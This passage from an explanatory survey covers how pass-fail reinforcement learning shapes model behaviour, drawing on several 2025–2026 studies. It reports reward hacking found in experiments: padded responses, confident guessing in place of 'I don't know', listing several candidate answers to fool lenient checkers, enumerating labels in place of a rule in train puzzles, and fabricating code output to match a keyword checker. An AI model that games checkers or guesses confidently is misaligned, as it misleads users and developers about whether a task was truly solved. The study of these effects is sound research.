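In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model separately with GRPO and GSPO, keeping everything else the same. Responses got longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO, even though both methods divide by length.

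Their explanation is that GSPO, with commonly used settings, clips more failing responses than passing ones. In GRPO, the push from failures towards length and the push from successes towards brevity roughly balance, as they did in the calculation above. Suppose clipping removes half of the failures from that calculation. The average weight for stopping then becomes

0.25 × 0.0015 − 0.375 × 0.0005 ≈ +0.00019,

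compared with about +0.00002 for continuing, so training now favours the short response.

LUSPO, a remedy from Liu, Yin and colleagues, multiplies each response's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. Compared with GSPO, it raised the average response from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens in a 7-billion-parameter text model and from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens in a 30-billion-parameter one. Average scores on mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 37.3% to 41.3% in the smaller model and from 68.0% to 80.0% in the larger. GSPO had evidently suppressed useful reasoning along with any padding. For both methods, the reward also included the same points for format and the same deduction for responses close to the maximum length.

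A token-level loss similarly gives each token equal weight, however long its response. In *Ring-Zero*, a study of pass-fail training on models of up to a trillion parameters, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested such a loss on a 104-billion-parameter model, and responses grew substantially. When they instead divided each response's loss by its length, response length stayed flat. This looks like the opposite of what Liu, Chen and colleagues found with Dr. GRPO.

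| Model | Update rule | Divides by response length? | Response length in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, text | GRPO | Yes | Kept growing after reward gains slowed |
| 1.5B, text | Dr. GRPO | No | Grew at first, then stayed under control |
| 7B, vision and text | GRPO | Yes | Grew |
| 7B, vision and text | GSPO | Yes | Fell |
| 7B, vision and text | LUSPO | No | Stable |
| 104B, text | Loss averaged within each response | Yes | Flat |
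| 104B, text | Token-level loss | No | Grew |

Tang and colleagues attribute their result to the token-level loss, which reinforces long correct responses more than short ones. But it also penalizes long failures more, so the explanation works only if long responses pass more often than short ones. That is plausible early in their training, because they started from a base model that rarely wrote out its steps, and more reasoning would have helped it. Dividing by length would then have slowed useful growth by giving extra weight to short successes. Differences in clipping, model size and tasks could also matter, and neither group ran the experiments that would separate these causes. Knowing whether a training method divides by length is not enough to predict whether average length will rise or fall.

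### Length inertia in Ring-Zero

Some of the growth in Ring-Zero's responses is hard to attribute to useful reasoning. Tang and colleagues found that, as training continued, the model kept writing longer responses even to simple questions that it already got right on its first attempt. They call this pattern "length inertia".

They also attribute this to the token-level loss, but the habit more likely spread from harder questions. When every attempt at an easy question passes, all the advantages are zero, so the question has no direct effect on length. Because the same parameters produce all the responses, though, a tendency to write more that raises the pass rate on hard problems can also cause padding on easy ones.

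The maximum response length, or window, also affected how long responses became. Tang and colleagues compared training runs with windows of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the larger window, the average response was nearly twice as long, but the reward was only marginally higher. Responses became longer across all problems, not mainly on the difficult ones.

Tang and colleagues' clearest case of padding came from a loose format rule. At first the format only required the model to put its reasoning between two tags. Responses grew much longer while the reward stayed flat, and when the researchers read them, they found endless garbled text after the answer, where it could not make the answer more correct. They then changed the rule so that a response earned credit only if it closed its answer with a tag and produced the end marker immediately afterwards. This stopped the runaway growth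 without penalizing length.

The loose rule explains why the trailing text could persist, but it doesn't fully explain why the text grew. A reward that ignores this text doesn't favor writing it over stopping. Either some other part of the training must have favored more of it, or the model drifted toward writing more because nothing penalized it.

### When training shortens responses

Pass-fail training can also make responses shorter, sometimes drastically. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO with an outcome reward held response length steady for a short time, after which it fell almost to zero. The model had learned to give terse answers with hardly any reasoning, because these were enough to earn the reward. (A version that also graded the reasoning had the opposite problem, and its responses grew without limit unless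 the developers added a length penalty.)

The choice of training tasks can determine whether responses grow or shrink, even when the update rule stays the same. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained their vision-language model with GSPO on science questions and charts, its responses became much shorter. When they added mathematics problems that need more complex reasoning, its responses grew longer.

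Responses may also shorten as a model improves. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on three sets of four competition problems, which it initially solved between 16% and 38% of the time. Under both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose and responses became shorter in every set. Part of the drop in length may come from having fewer failed attempts, which tend to be longer. This would lower the average even if neither correct nor failed responses got shorter.

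A tight length limit can act as a penalty on long responses even when the reward has no deduction for length. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs within 4,096 tokens. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the response contained no code block. Early responses often reached the limit before they were finished, so finishing sooner earned more. One model's score rose from 0.49 to 0.90 during training, though Plesner and colleagues note that they can't fully separate better programming from better formatting in gains like this.

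Responses can shrink because training is unstable, as they did in a preliminary run that Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) describe in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks fell as the responses got shorter. The run made many updates from each batch of attempts, so the model had already changed by the time it learned from the later attempts. With one update per batch, responses grew steadily and scores stayed stable. A developer watching only the token count could have mistaken the shorter responses for efficiency.

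### Telling padding from useful reasoning

On one benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, Fatemi and colleagues found that a small reasoning model used an average of 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. Hard problems take longer and also produce more failures, so a gap would appear even if every token were useful. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the extra 8,000 tokens caused the errors.

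Comparing responses to the same question removes much of this problem. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for that reason, and finds that even correct responses can be long because of excessive reflection. But even if the longer responses to a question are wrong more often, that doesn't prove that length causes the errors, since a model that has taken a wrong approach may keep writing because it hasn't found an answer.

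Truncation is a more direct test, in which a researcher stops an attempt at several points, makes the model answer immediately and measures how often it passes. If cutting attempts from 6,000 tokens to 3,000 leaves the pass rate unchanged, the second half was padding on that task. The test needs many attempts, because a small sample could easily miss the benefit of a check that catches an error once in fifty attempts.

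Tang and colleagues' final model offers a similar comparison, because they trained it to work at three levels of effort. These are its scores on two mathematics competitions:

| Effort | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

Going from low to medium effort adds about 5,700 tokens and raises scores by 22 percentage points on both competitions. Going from medium to high adds another 12,700 tokens but raises the AIME score by only 0.6 points, so the extra text there is close to padding. On HMMT, which is harder for this model, a similar amount of extra text is useful, raising the score by 4.3 points.

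Another approach is to train a model to write less and check whether its accuracy falls. Fatemi and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model a second phase of PPO on just eight problems that it could sometimes solve. Its average response across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The average rose only because of a large gain on a multiple-choice science test; accuracy fell by between one and three points on all three mathematics benchmarks. Most of the text the model stopped writing was probably padding, but some of it seems to have been useful.

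Nohara and colleagues trained models to a range of average response lengths, mostly by varying the strength of a length penalty. Accuracy often peaked at a middle length. One 4-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% of the problems from an earlier AIME when it averaged about 6,600 tokens per response, but 19.5% when it was trained without a length penalty and averaged more than 12,000. The pattern remained in the model they retested with a higher limit on response length, so cut-off responses don't fully explain the decline.

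When Nohara and colleagues took many samples per problem, however, the most common answer was correct more often as responses grew, even where the accuracy of individual responses had levelled off or fallen. Suppose, for example, that a model with short responses is right 100% of the time on one problem and 40% on another, where it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 70%, but its most common answer is right on only the first problem. A model with longer responses that is right 75% and 55% of the time averages only 65%, yet its most common answer is right on both.

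So the same long reasoning can be wasteful for someone who runs the model once and worthwhile for someone who runs it fifty times and takes a vote. A pass-fail reward grades each attempt separately, so it gives no credit for the reasoning's value in a vote. The best length also depends on difficulty. On the hardest benchmark that Nohara and colleagues used, two of the three models were still improving at the longest lengths tested.

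### Conditions for padding

A pass-fail reward doesn't favour padding by itself. Padding grows only when the window is much larger than the task requires, the checker ignores surplus text, and something else in the training favours longer responses.

One possible cause of longer responses is an update rule that weakens the penalty for long failures. In GRPO, this effect occurs only on tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Nohara and colleagues accidentally found some evidence for it when they tried to reproduce a method that trains only on the shorter half of each group of attempts. Their model's responses got longer instead of shorter. They suspect that excluding the long attempts also removed the long failures, so training no longer discouraged them.

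Responses also grow because longer reasoning raises the pass rate on some hard tasks. If the model doesn't learn to tell these from easy tasks, it will write at length on both. Changing the divisor won't fix this kind of padding, because the growth began with text that helped the model pass.

Both pushes disappear or reverse when short answers pass just as often, when long responses hit the length limit before they finish, or when clipping removes too many failures. This is why, under the same 0-or-1 reward, responses can double in length in one experiment and shrink to almost nothing in another.

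Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that write a single response to a question. An agent like the one working on DeepChem also uses tokens for commands, and the same arithmetic would apply to them. If the update divides by length, a failed attempt with forty commands is penalized less per token than one with six. But each command brings back new information, so a longer attempt by an agent may be more useful than longer unaided reasoning, and the balance between useful work and padding could be quite different.

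## Guessing and listing several answers

Guessing and listing several answers can raise the chance of a pass, so a pass-fail reward can favour them directly. Guessing helps whenever a wrong answer earns the same 0 as no answer, but listing helps only if the checker ignores the wrong answers next to the right one. Padding doesn't raise the chance of a pass, so it grows only if something else in the training favours longer responses.

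### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In the DeepChem example, a patch with a 5% chance of being right earned more on average than admitting failure. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more whenever p is above zero, even for a random guess at someone's birthday, where p is about 1/365.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. Its grader gives every response either 1 or 0, and always gives 0 to an abstention. The model's information leaves open which answers the grader accepts, but guarantees that at least one is right. If the number of possible answers is finite, at least one must have a positive chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof requires that a right answer exists. If a question has none,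 every response scores 0, so an invented answer scores the same as an abstention.

As with extra tries, training can favour guessing even if the model doesn't work any of this out. If the model guesses in half of its attempts at a question and abstains in the other half, and each guess has a probability p = 0.1 of being right, then in a large group the expected advantage is +0.05 for a guess and −0.05 for an abstention.

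Pass-fail rewards only weakly encourage guessing when a guess is very unlikely to be right, though. If all eight attempts in a group guess a birthday at random, there is about a 98% chance that all eight are wrong, and such a group has no effect on training. A habit of guessing more likely develops on questions where guesses are right fairly often, then spreads to questions where they almost never are.

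### The argument about benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks and on hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently.

The first is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

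The second part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Developers choose between models and methods partly by their benchmark scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that says "I don't know" when unsure. The tenth may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains false statements.

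An updated version of the paper (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*) adds experiments. One compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a note that only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Note in the prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
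| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. With the note, GPT-5-mini answers almost every question and becomes the more accurate of the two. About 9% of its additional answers were right, and this scoring does not penalize the wrong ones. An instruction alone can therefore greatly change how often a model guesses. Of the questions that GPT-5-mini failed to answer correctly, it guessed on 25% without the note and 98% with it.

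In another experiment, four models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers differed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% but lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy also fell for the other three models, so a developer who judged the method by accuracy alone would reject it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search won't eliminate the problem, because some questions will always lack a findable answer and the incentive to guess returns whenever a search fails. They also think the existing hallucination benchmarks are too few to outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing, so they would rather change how the main ones score answers.

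A harder objection is that the proof shows which behaviour scores best, but developers may not produce that behaviour. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They affect a model only through its developers' choices, and developers can evidently resist the incentive, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions lower its accuracy on SimpleQA. Hallucinations may also have other causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about scoring but adds that training on human preferences rewards confident responses, and that models lack a way to estimate what they don't know. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not change either.

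A pass-fail reward in training leads to guessing more directly, because it doesn't depend on anyone choosing a model by its score. Vempala makes this point in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, about training after pretraining, which he says penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. But he and his co-authors did not train a model to test it.

### Refusals before and after training

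Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) did run such a test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. In ordinary training all the problems were meant to be solvable, so this reply always received a reward of 0.

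To measure refusals, the researchers had another model, o3-mini, make solvable problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact, making a condition vague or removing the question itself. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting at 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The altered version doesn't say that the integers start at 1. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 integers and answered that 37 had been erased.

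The tests consisted of 246 rewritten problems that people had checked, 600 unanswerable word problems from an earlier dataset and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. After ordinary training, every model refused less often on all three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, declined 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. In the worst cases the refusal rate fell by more than 80%. However, the models' average refusal rates were already low before training, at 20% or less.

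This fits the arithmetic of guessing, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training problems. A model trained only on solvable problems might learn to treat every problem as solvable, regardless of the reward for declining to answer.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

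| Model | Rewritten problems declined | Factual questions declined | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models learned to decline most unanswerable questions, including factual ones, although all the training problems were mathematical. Accuracy fell most on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition. No model lost more than five percentage points on any of the other four mathematics benchmarks. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, and the smallest model lost ten points on it while barely learning to decline, so greater caution can't explain all of the losses.

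The right share of unanswerable problems depended on the model. A 1% share had little effect on any of them. The smallest model needed a 30% share before it declined to answer about 90% of unanswerable problems. At 50%, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

The reward in this experiment is still pass-fail, and declining a solvable problem still earns 0. It changes the incentive only because the model can't always tell which problems are solvable. Let u be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, judging from the prompt, and p the chance that the model's answer is right if the problem is solvable. Declining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so declining is better when

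p < u/(1 − u).

If a model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart at all, u is the share of unanswerable problems in training. When that share is 10%, the model should decline if p is below 0.11. At 30% the threshold is 0.43, and at 50% it is 1, so the model should never answer. A model that recognizes missing information does better than this, but a large share of unanswerable problems still encourages it to decline hard problems it might have solved. This could account for some of the accuracy lost at 50%, although those models also practised on half as many solvable problems.

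Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty, but the evidence is incomplete because they measured accuracy only on mathematics. A model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also decline many that it could answer. In a manual check, about 87% of o3-mini's rewrites were sound, so training probably also rewarded models for declining some solvable problems.

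### When any mention of the right answer counts

A model that lists several answers exploits a different weakness, a checker that accepts any response mentioning the right answer. Suppose a question has one right answer, and the model's three best candidates have chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right. The model earns 0.4 on average by giving the first candidate, 0.7 by giving the first two and 0.8 by giving all three. The chances add up because only one candidate can be right, whereas independent tries can succeed more than once and so follow the formula for P given earlier.

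Listing k incompatible candidates gives an expected reward of p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ, so adding another never lowers the expected reward. But the expected share of correct answers falls from 40% with one candidate to 27% with three.

Developers of search agents, which look up information before answering, have tried stricter rules. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines two common ones. Exact match gives 1 only if the whole answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

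F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If every candidate is a single word, a list of k words that includes the right one has P = 1/k and R = 1, so its F1 score is 2/(k + 1). The average rewards in the example are then:

| Response | Any mention counts | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| First two | 0.70 | 0 | 0.47 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |

Exact match gives any list a score of zero. F1 discourages long lists, but here it still rewards two candidates more than one. With one-word answers, adding a second candidate raises the expected score whenever it is more than half as likely to be correct as the first.

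### Search agents that listed answers

Several groups have seen agents exploit loose matching. In preliminary experiments for *ZeroSearch* (2025), the model tended to write very long answers, which were more likely to contain the correct one. *ZeroSearch* calls the reward used in these experiments "exact match", but a strict exact match would give a long answer no credit, so the checker probably accepted any response that contained the correct answer. *ZeroSearch* then switched to an F1 reward.

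Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, compared exact match, matching by mention and F1 as training rewards. Matching by mention produced long answers with irrelevant content, and they chose F1 for their main model. One of their two test scores still counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer. This matters less in testing than in training, because the model doesn't learn from the test score, but the score could favour a model that has learned to list several answers.

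A length penalty may be too lenient to stop lists. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, first rewarded recall, the R in the formula above, which ignores surplus words entirely. The model responded by stuffing its answers with candidates. They then subtracted

0.2 × log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length)),

with a minimum deduction of 0 and a maximum of 0.8. The model kept listing candidates, and the formula suggests why. An answer can be eight times as long as the reference without any deduction, which leaves room for about eight candidates of the same length. At sixteen times the length the deduction is only 0.2, so doubling the list from eight candidates to sixteen still pays if it adds more than 0.2 to the chance of including the right answer.

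A language model worked better as the judge. It gave 1 if the answer agreed with the reference and 0 if it didn't. It can reject a list of incompatible answers, but Kalai and colleagues note that such judges sometimes accept long, incorrect responses, even in mathematics.

### Redundant words in emotion recognition

A model can also inflate a score that does measure precision, if the score treats different words as the same answer. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos using any words. Several emotions can be right at once, and the reward was a graded score similar to F1 rather than pass-fail. Before calculating the score, the checker merges synonyms and groups related emotions using emotion wheels, which are diagrams that sort specific feelings under broader ones.

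Merging synonyms prevents the checker from marking "joyful" as wrong when the label is "happy". But "happy, joyful" then scores the same as "happy", so the second word isn't penalized. If the checker doesn't group the two words as expected, the extra one may match a label that the first one missed. During training, the model started giving long answers full of redundant emotion words. Some of the added words name the same emotion, which is padding, and others name a different one, which is closer to hedging.

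Lian and colleagues tested three penalties for giving more words than there are correct labels. Each multiplies the score by a factor below 1. The third column shows this factor for six words when three labels are correct. The last two columns show scores on the study's test of free-form emotion recognition, first from one run and then averaged over three runs.

| Penalty | Factor for n words and m labels | Example | Score, one run | Score, three runs |
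|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 | Not given |
| Strict | 1/(n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 | 67.74 |
| Medium | m/n | 0.50 | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| Loose | log m/log n | 0.61 | 68.05 | 68.00 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers and lowered the score by less than one point. Lian and colleagues advise against the strict one because it made the reward deteriorate. The medium and loose penalties performed about equally well, as the difference between them over three runs was smaller than the variation from run to run. The loose penalty is harsh when only one label is correct, because log m is then zero and, by the published formula, any second word reduces the reward to zero.

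The habit of naming many emotions may also have carried over to other tasks. The trained model did slightly worse at sentiment analysis, where it only had to tell whether someone's attitude was positive or negative. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model naming several fine-grained emotions when one simple label was enough.

### Accepting only one final answer

The simplest way to stop listing is to fail any response that gives more than one final answer. In the example with chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the model then does best by submitting the first candidate, which has an expected reward of 0.4. It can still consider the other two in its reasoning, and doing so may help it choose.

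This rule doesn't reduce the incentive to guess, because even an unlikely answer scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty. It can also hide uncertainty that a list would have revealed, since a reader who sees three incompatible answers can tell that the model's answer is uncertain. Removing the incentive requires a different reward, such as one that deducts points for wrong answers.

### Training for several answers with stated chances

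Sometimes several answers are more useful than one. A doctor with incomplete information may want a list of possible diagnoses, ideally with the probability of each. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give such lists. It had to produce exactly three different answers, and its reward depended on how many were right.

If only one answer can be right, this reward gives the same score as matching by mention, so the three candidates in the example would earn 0.8. But here the developer asks for the list and fixes its length, so the model can't gain by adding a fourth candidate. In a second version, the model also states the probability that each answer is right and loses reward if the probabilities are inaccurate, so the list states its doubt openly instead of hedging.

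Puri and colleagues compared the first version with a model that they trained to give one answer and then ran three times.

| Task | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of a single answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.62 → 0.79 | 50% → 42% | 1,191 → 677 |
| Questions with missing information | 0.17 → 0.27 | 19% → 19% | 1,466 → 544 |
| Short Python programs | 0.98 → 1.35 | 29% → 49% | 512 → 235 |

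The model trained to list found more correct answers on all three tasks and used at most about half as many tokens. It did better partly because the single-answer model often repeated answers when run three times. But on medical diagnosis, the first answer in the list was right less often than the single-answer model's answer, so ordinary training was better for someone who needs only one diagnosis.

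The stated chances were accurate on some tasks and misleading on others. For the first answer in each medical list, the average gap between stated chance and actual accuracy was one percentage point, compared with 16 for the version without the deduction. On the questions with missing information, the gap was 31 points, compared with 13 for a single-answer model trained with a similar deduction. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three chances add up to 1, for example 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which would lead a reader to conclude that one of the answers had to be right. The right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

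## Enumerating cases and repeating tries

Trained agents use brute force in two main ways. They list the right output for every case the checker grades, without finding the rule behind those cases, or they repeat tries until a test passes. Neither method changes the checker, so both differ from tampering with the tests.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied listing with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short rule that explains the labels. In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A real rule would be

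`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

This means that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. A list of labels would be

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

The prompt asks for the pattern in the trains' attributes, but the list contains no pattern, so it is no help in labeling a third train. A checker that only compares labels still accepts both the list and an answer that states the pattern.

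To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues check each answer again on a copy of the puzzle with new names for the trains and cars. Train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, for example, while the colours stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because the copy has no train0. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The test needs only the model's answer, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. It can miss a list that identifies each eastbound train by a full description of its cars, because that list would still pass after the renaming.

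Some answers listed individual cases but were worded as rules. In one, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has one particular car, or another particular car, and so on through the puzzle. Helff and colleagues worry that training may encourage models to conceal this shortcut. But the task asks for a rule, so the model may have just been following the required format.

### How often models took the shortcut

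The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty, and each model answered each puzzle once. Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The table gives the counts for some of the models. (The paper's detailed counts, used here, differ from these totals by one.)

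| Model | Harder puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 59% | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 37% | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 8% | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 7% | 3 | 10 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 7% | 0 | 0 |

One small model, GPT-5-nano, produced almost three quarters of all the shortcuts. Without that model, there were 4 shortcuts on the easier levels and 128 on the harder ones, so the link with difficulty remains.

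GPT-5-mini seems to have used most of its extra reasoning to solve the puzzles, although Helff and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may go into finding shortcuts. At high effort, the model found about 210 more real rules on the harder levels than at low effort, and it took 82 more shortcuts.

GRPO's arithmetic may explain why difficulty matters. On an easy puzzle, nearly every attempt finds the rule, so an attempt that lists the labels instead gets no advantage over the others. On a hard puzzle, suppose seven attempts look for the rule and fail, while the eighth lists the labels and passes. The eighth gets an advantage of +0.875, so training makes listing more likely.

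The models that Helff and colleagues classify as not trained with RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took no shortcuts. This is weak evidence that RLVR causes shortcuts, because the models differ in many other ways and how OpenAI trained its models is partly presumed. Comparing two OLMo models is more informative. OLMo 3 32B had RLVR training and took no shortcuts, while OLMo 3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13.

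The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the checker that compares labels, and the other from a checker that uses renamed puzzles. The researchers tracked both checkers' scores, out of 10, in both runs.

In the run with the label checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the label score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in the checker, so this is good evidence that a checker with this weakness can cause listing. However, the experiment had only one run per checker and used one small model and one family of puzzles.

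*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that a similar incentive leads models to guess and check answers to science questions instead of deriving them. The paper doesn't test this conjecture by training a model.

### Repeating tries until a test passes

An agent that keeps retrying needs a test to know when to stop, and agents' own tests can be poor. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages. In 73.8% of stages, the agent finished with its own test passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages.

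These figures imply that the agents' tests accepted roughly 77% of correct work and 70% of incorrect work. By the earlier formula for self-tested tries, such a test would raise an agent's success rate from 20% to only about 22%. Broader tests helped somewhat. Stages passed 54.9% of the time when the agent's tests covered every criterion in the specification, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some.

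The value of q also depends on what the agent learns between tries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a retry with the same prompt, evidence and files uses nothing from the failure. In the model of repeated tries, it is another draw with the same q, but a useful error message can raise q for the next try.

Agents sometimes repeat a step without trying anything new. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran one test suite 22 times and another test 18 times without changing its patch, until it ran out of steps. These reruns were padding, because the earlier runs had already given a clear result. Rerunning a test can be reasonable if the first output was cut off or the command was wrong.

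A better test can help a search solve more problems in fewer steps. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compared eight ordinary samples per issue with a search over different locations and repairs. The search ran each bug-reproducing script with and without the patch. A script that passes without the patch is no evidence of a fix, so this comparison removes one common source of false positives. The search also ran the repository's tests and checked that they reached the changed lines. It resolved 52.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, against 46.8% for the eight samples, and used about half as many steps.

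Simply telling the agent to check its work again did much less. In 78% to 85% of those extra checks, the agent left the code unchanged.

### When training amplifies false positives

False positives matter more if training makes them more common. This is more likely when the checker's errors are consistent, because the same wrong answer earns the reward every time. Purely random errors mostly don't have this effect, because a wrong answer that passes once will usually fail the next time.

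Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed the final accuracy. Consistent false positives had very different effects depending on what the checker accepted:

- When it accepted any answer close to the right one, nearly every attempt passed after about 50 steps. The advantages then disappeared, and accuracy stopped improving too early.
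- When it accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly correct working. Accuracy again levelled off below what an accurate checker achieved.
- When it accepted any response containing "python", the model wrote code-like text and made up the output. Accuracy fell almost to zero.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the rewarded behaviour is before training and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. A behaviour that accompanies wrong answers can ruin the model if it is common at first. If it is rare, it tends to fade, because correct answers earn the reward more reliably.

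The checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors will lower final accuracy. In one test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer led to lower final accuracy than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted only half the range of wrong answers.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for growth. Let h be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. For correct responses (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected responses (N), let s be the change in the model's parameters that raises the log-probability of that group fastest. If the checker accepts every correct response, h grows when

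h‖s_H − s_G‖² + (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) > 0.

The first term is never negative, and it increases with h, other things being equal. Accepted errors can therefore reinforce themselves as they become more common. The second term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also pushes the model from correct responses towards accepted errors. It can also be negative enough to make accepted errors less common.

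Moya and colleagues tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to convert six digits into twelve using a table. The checker scored only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with only those two digits right, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers taught the model both to solve the task and to copy the hint.

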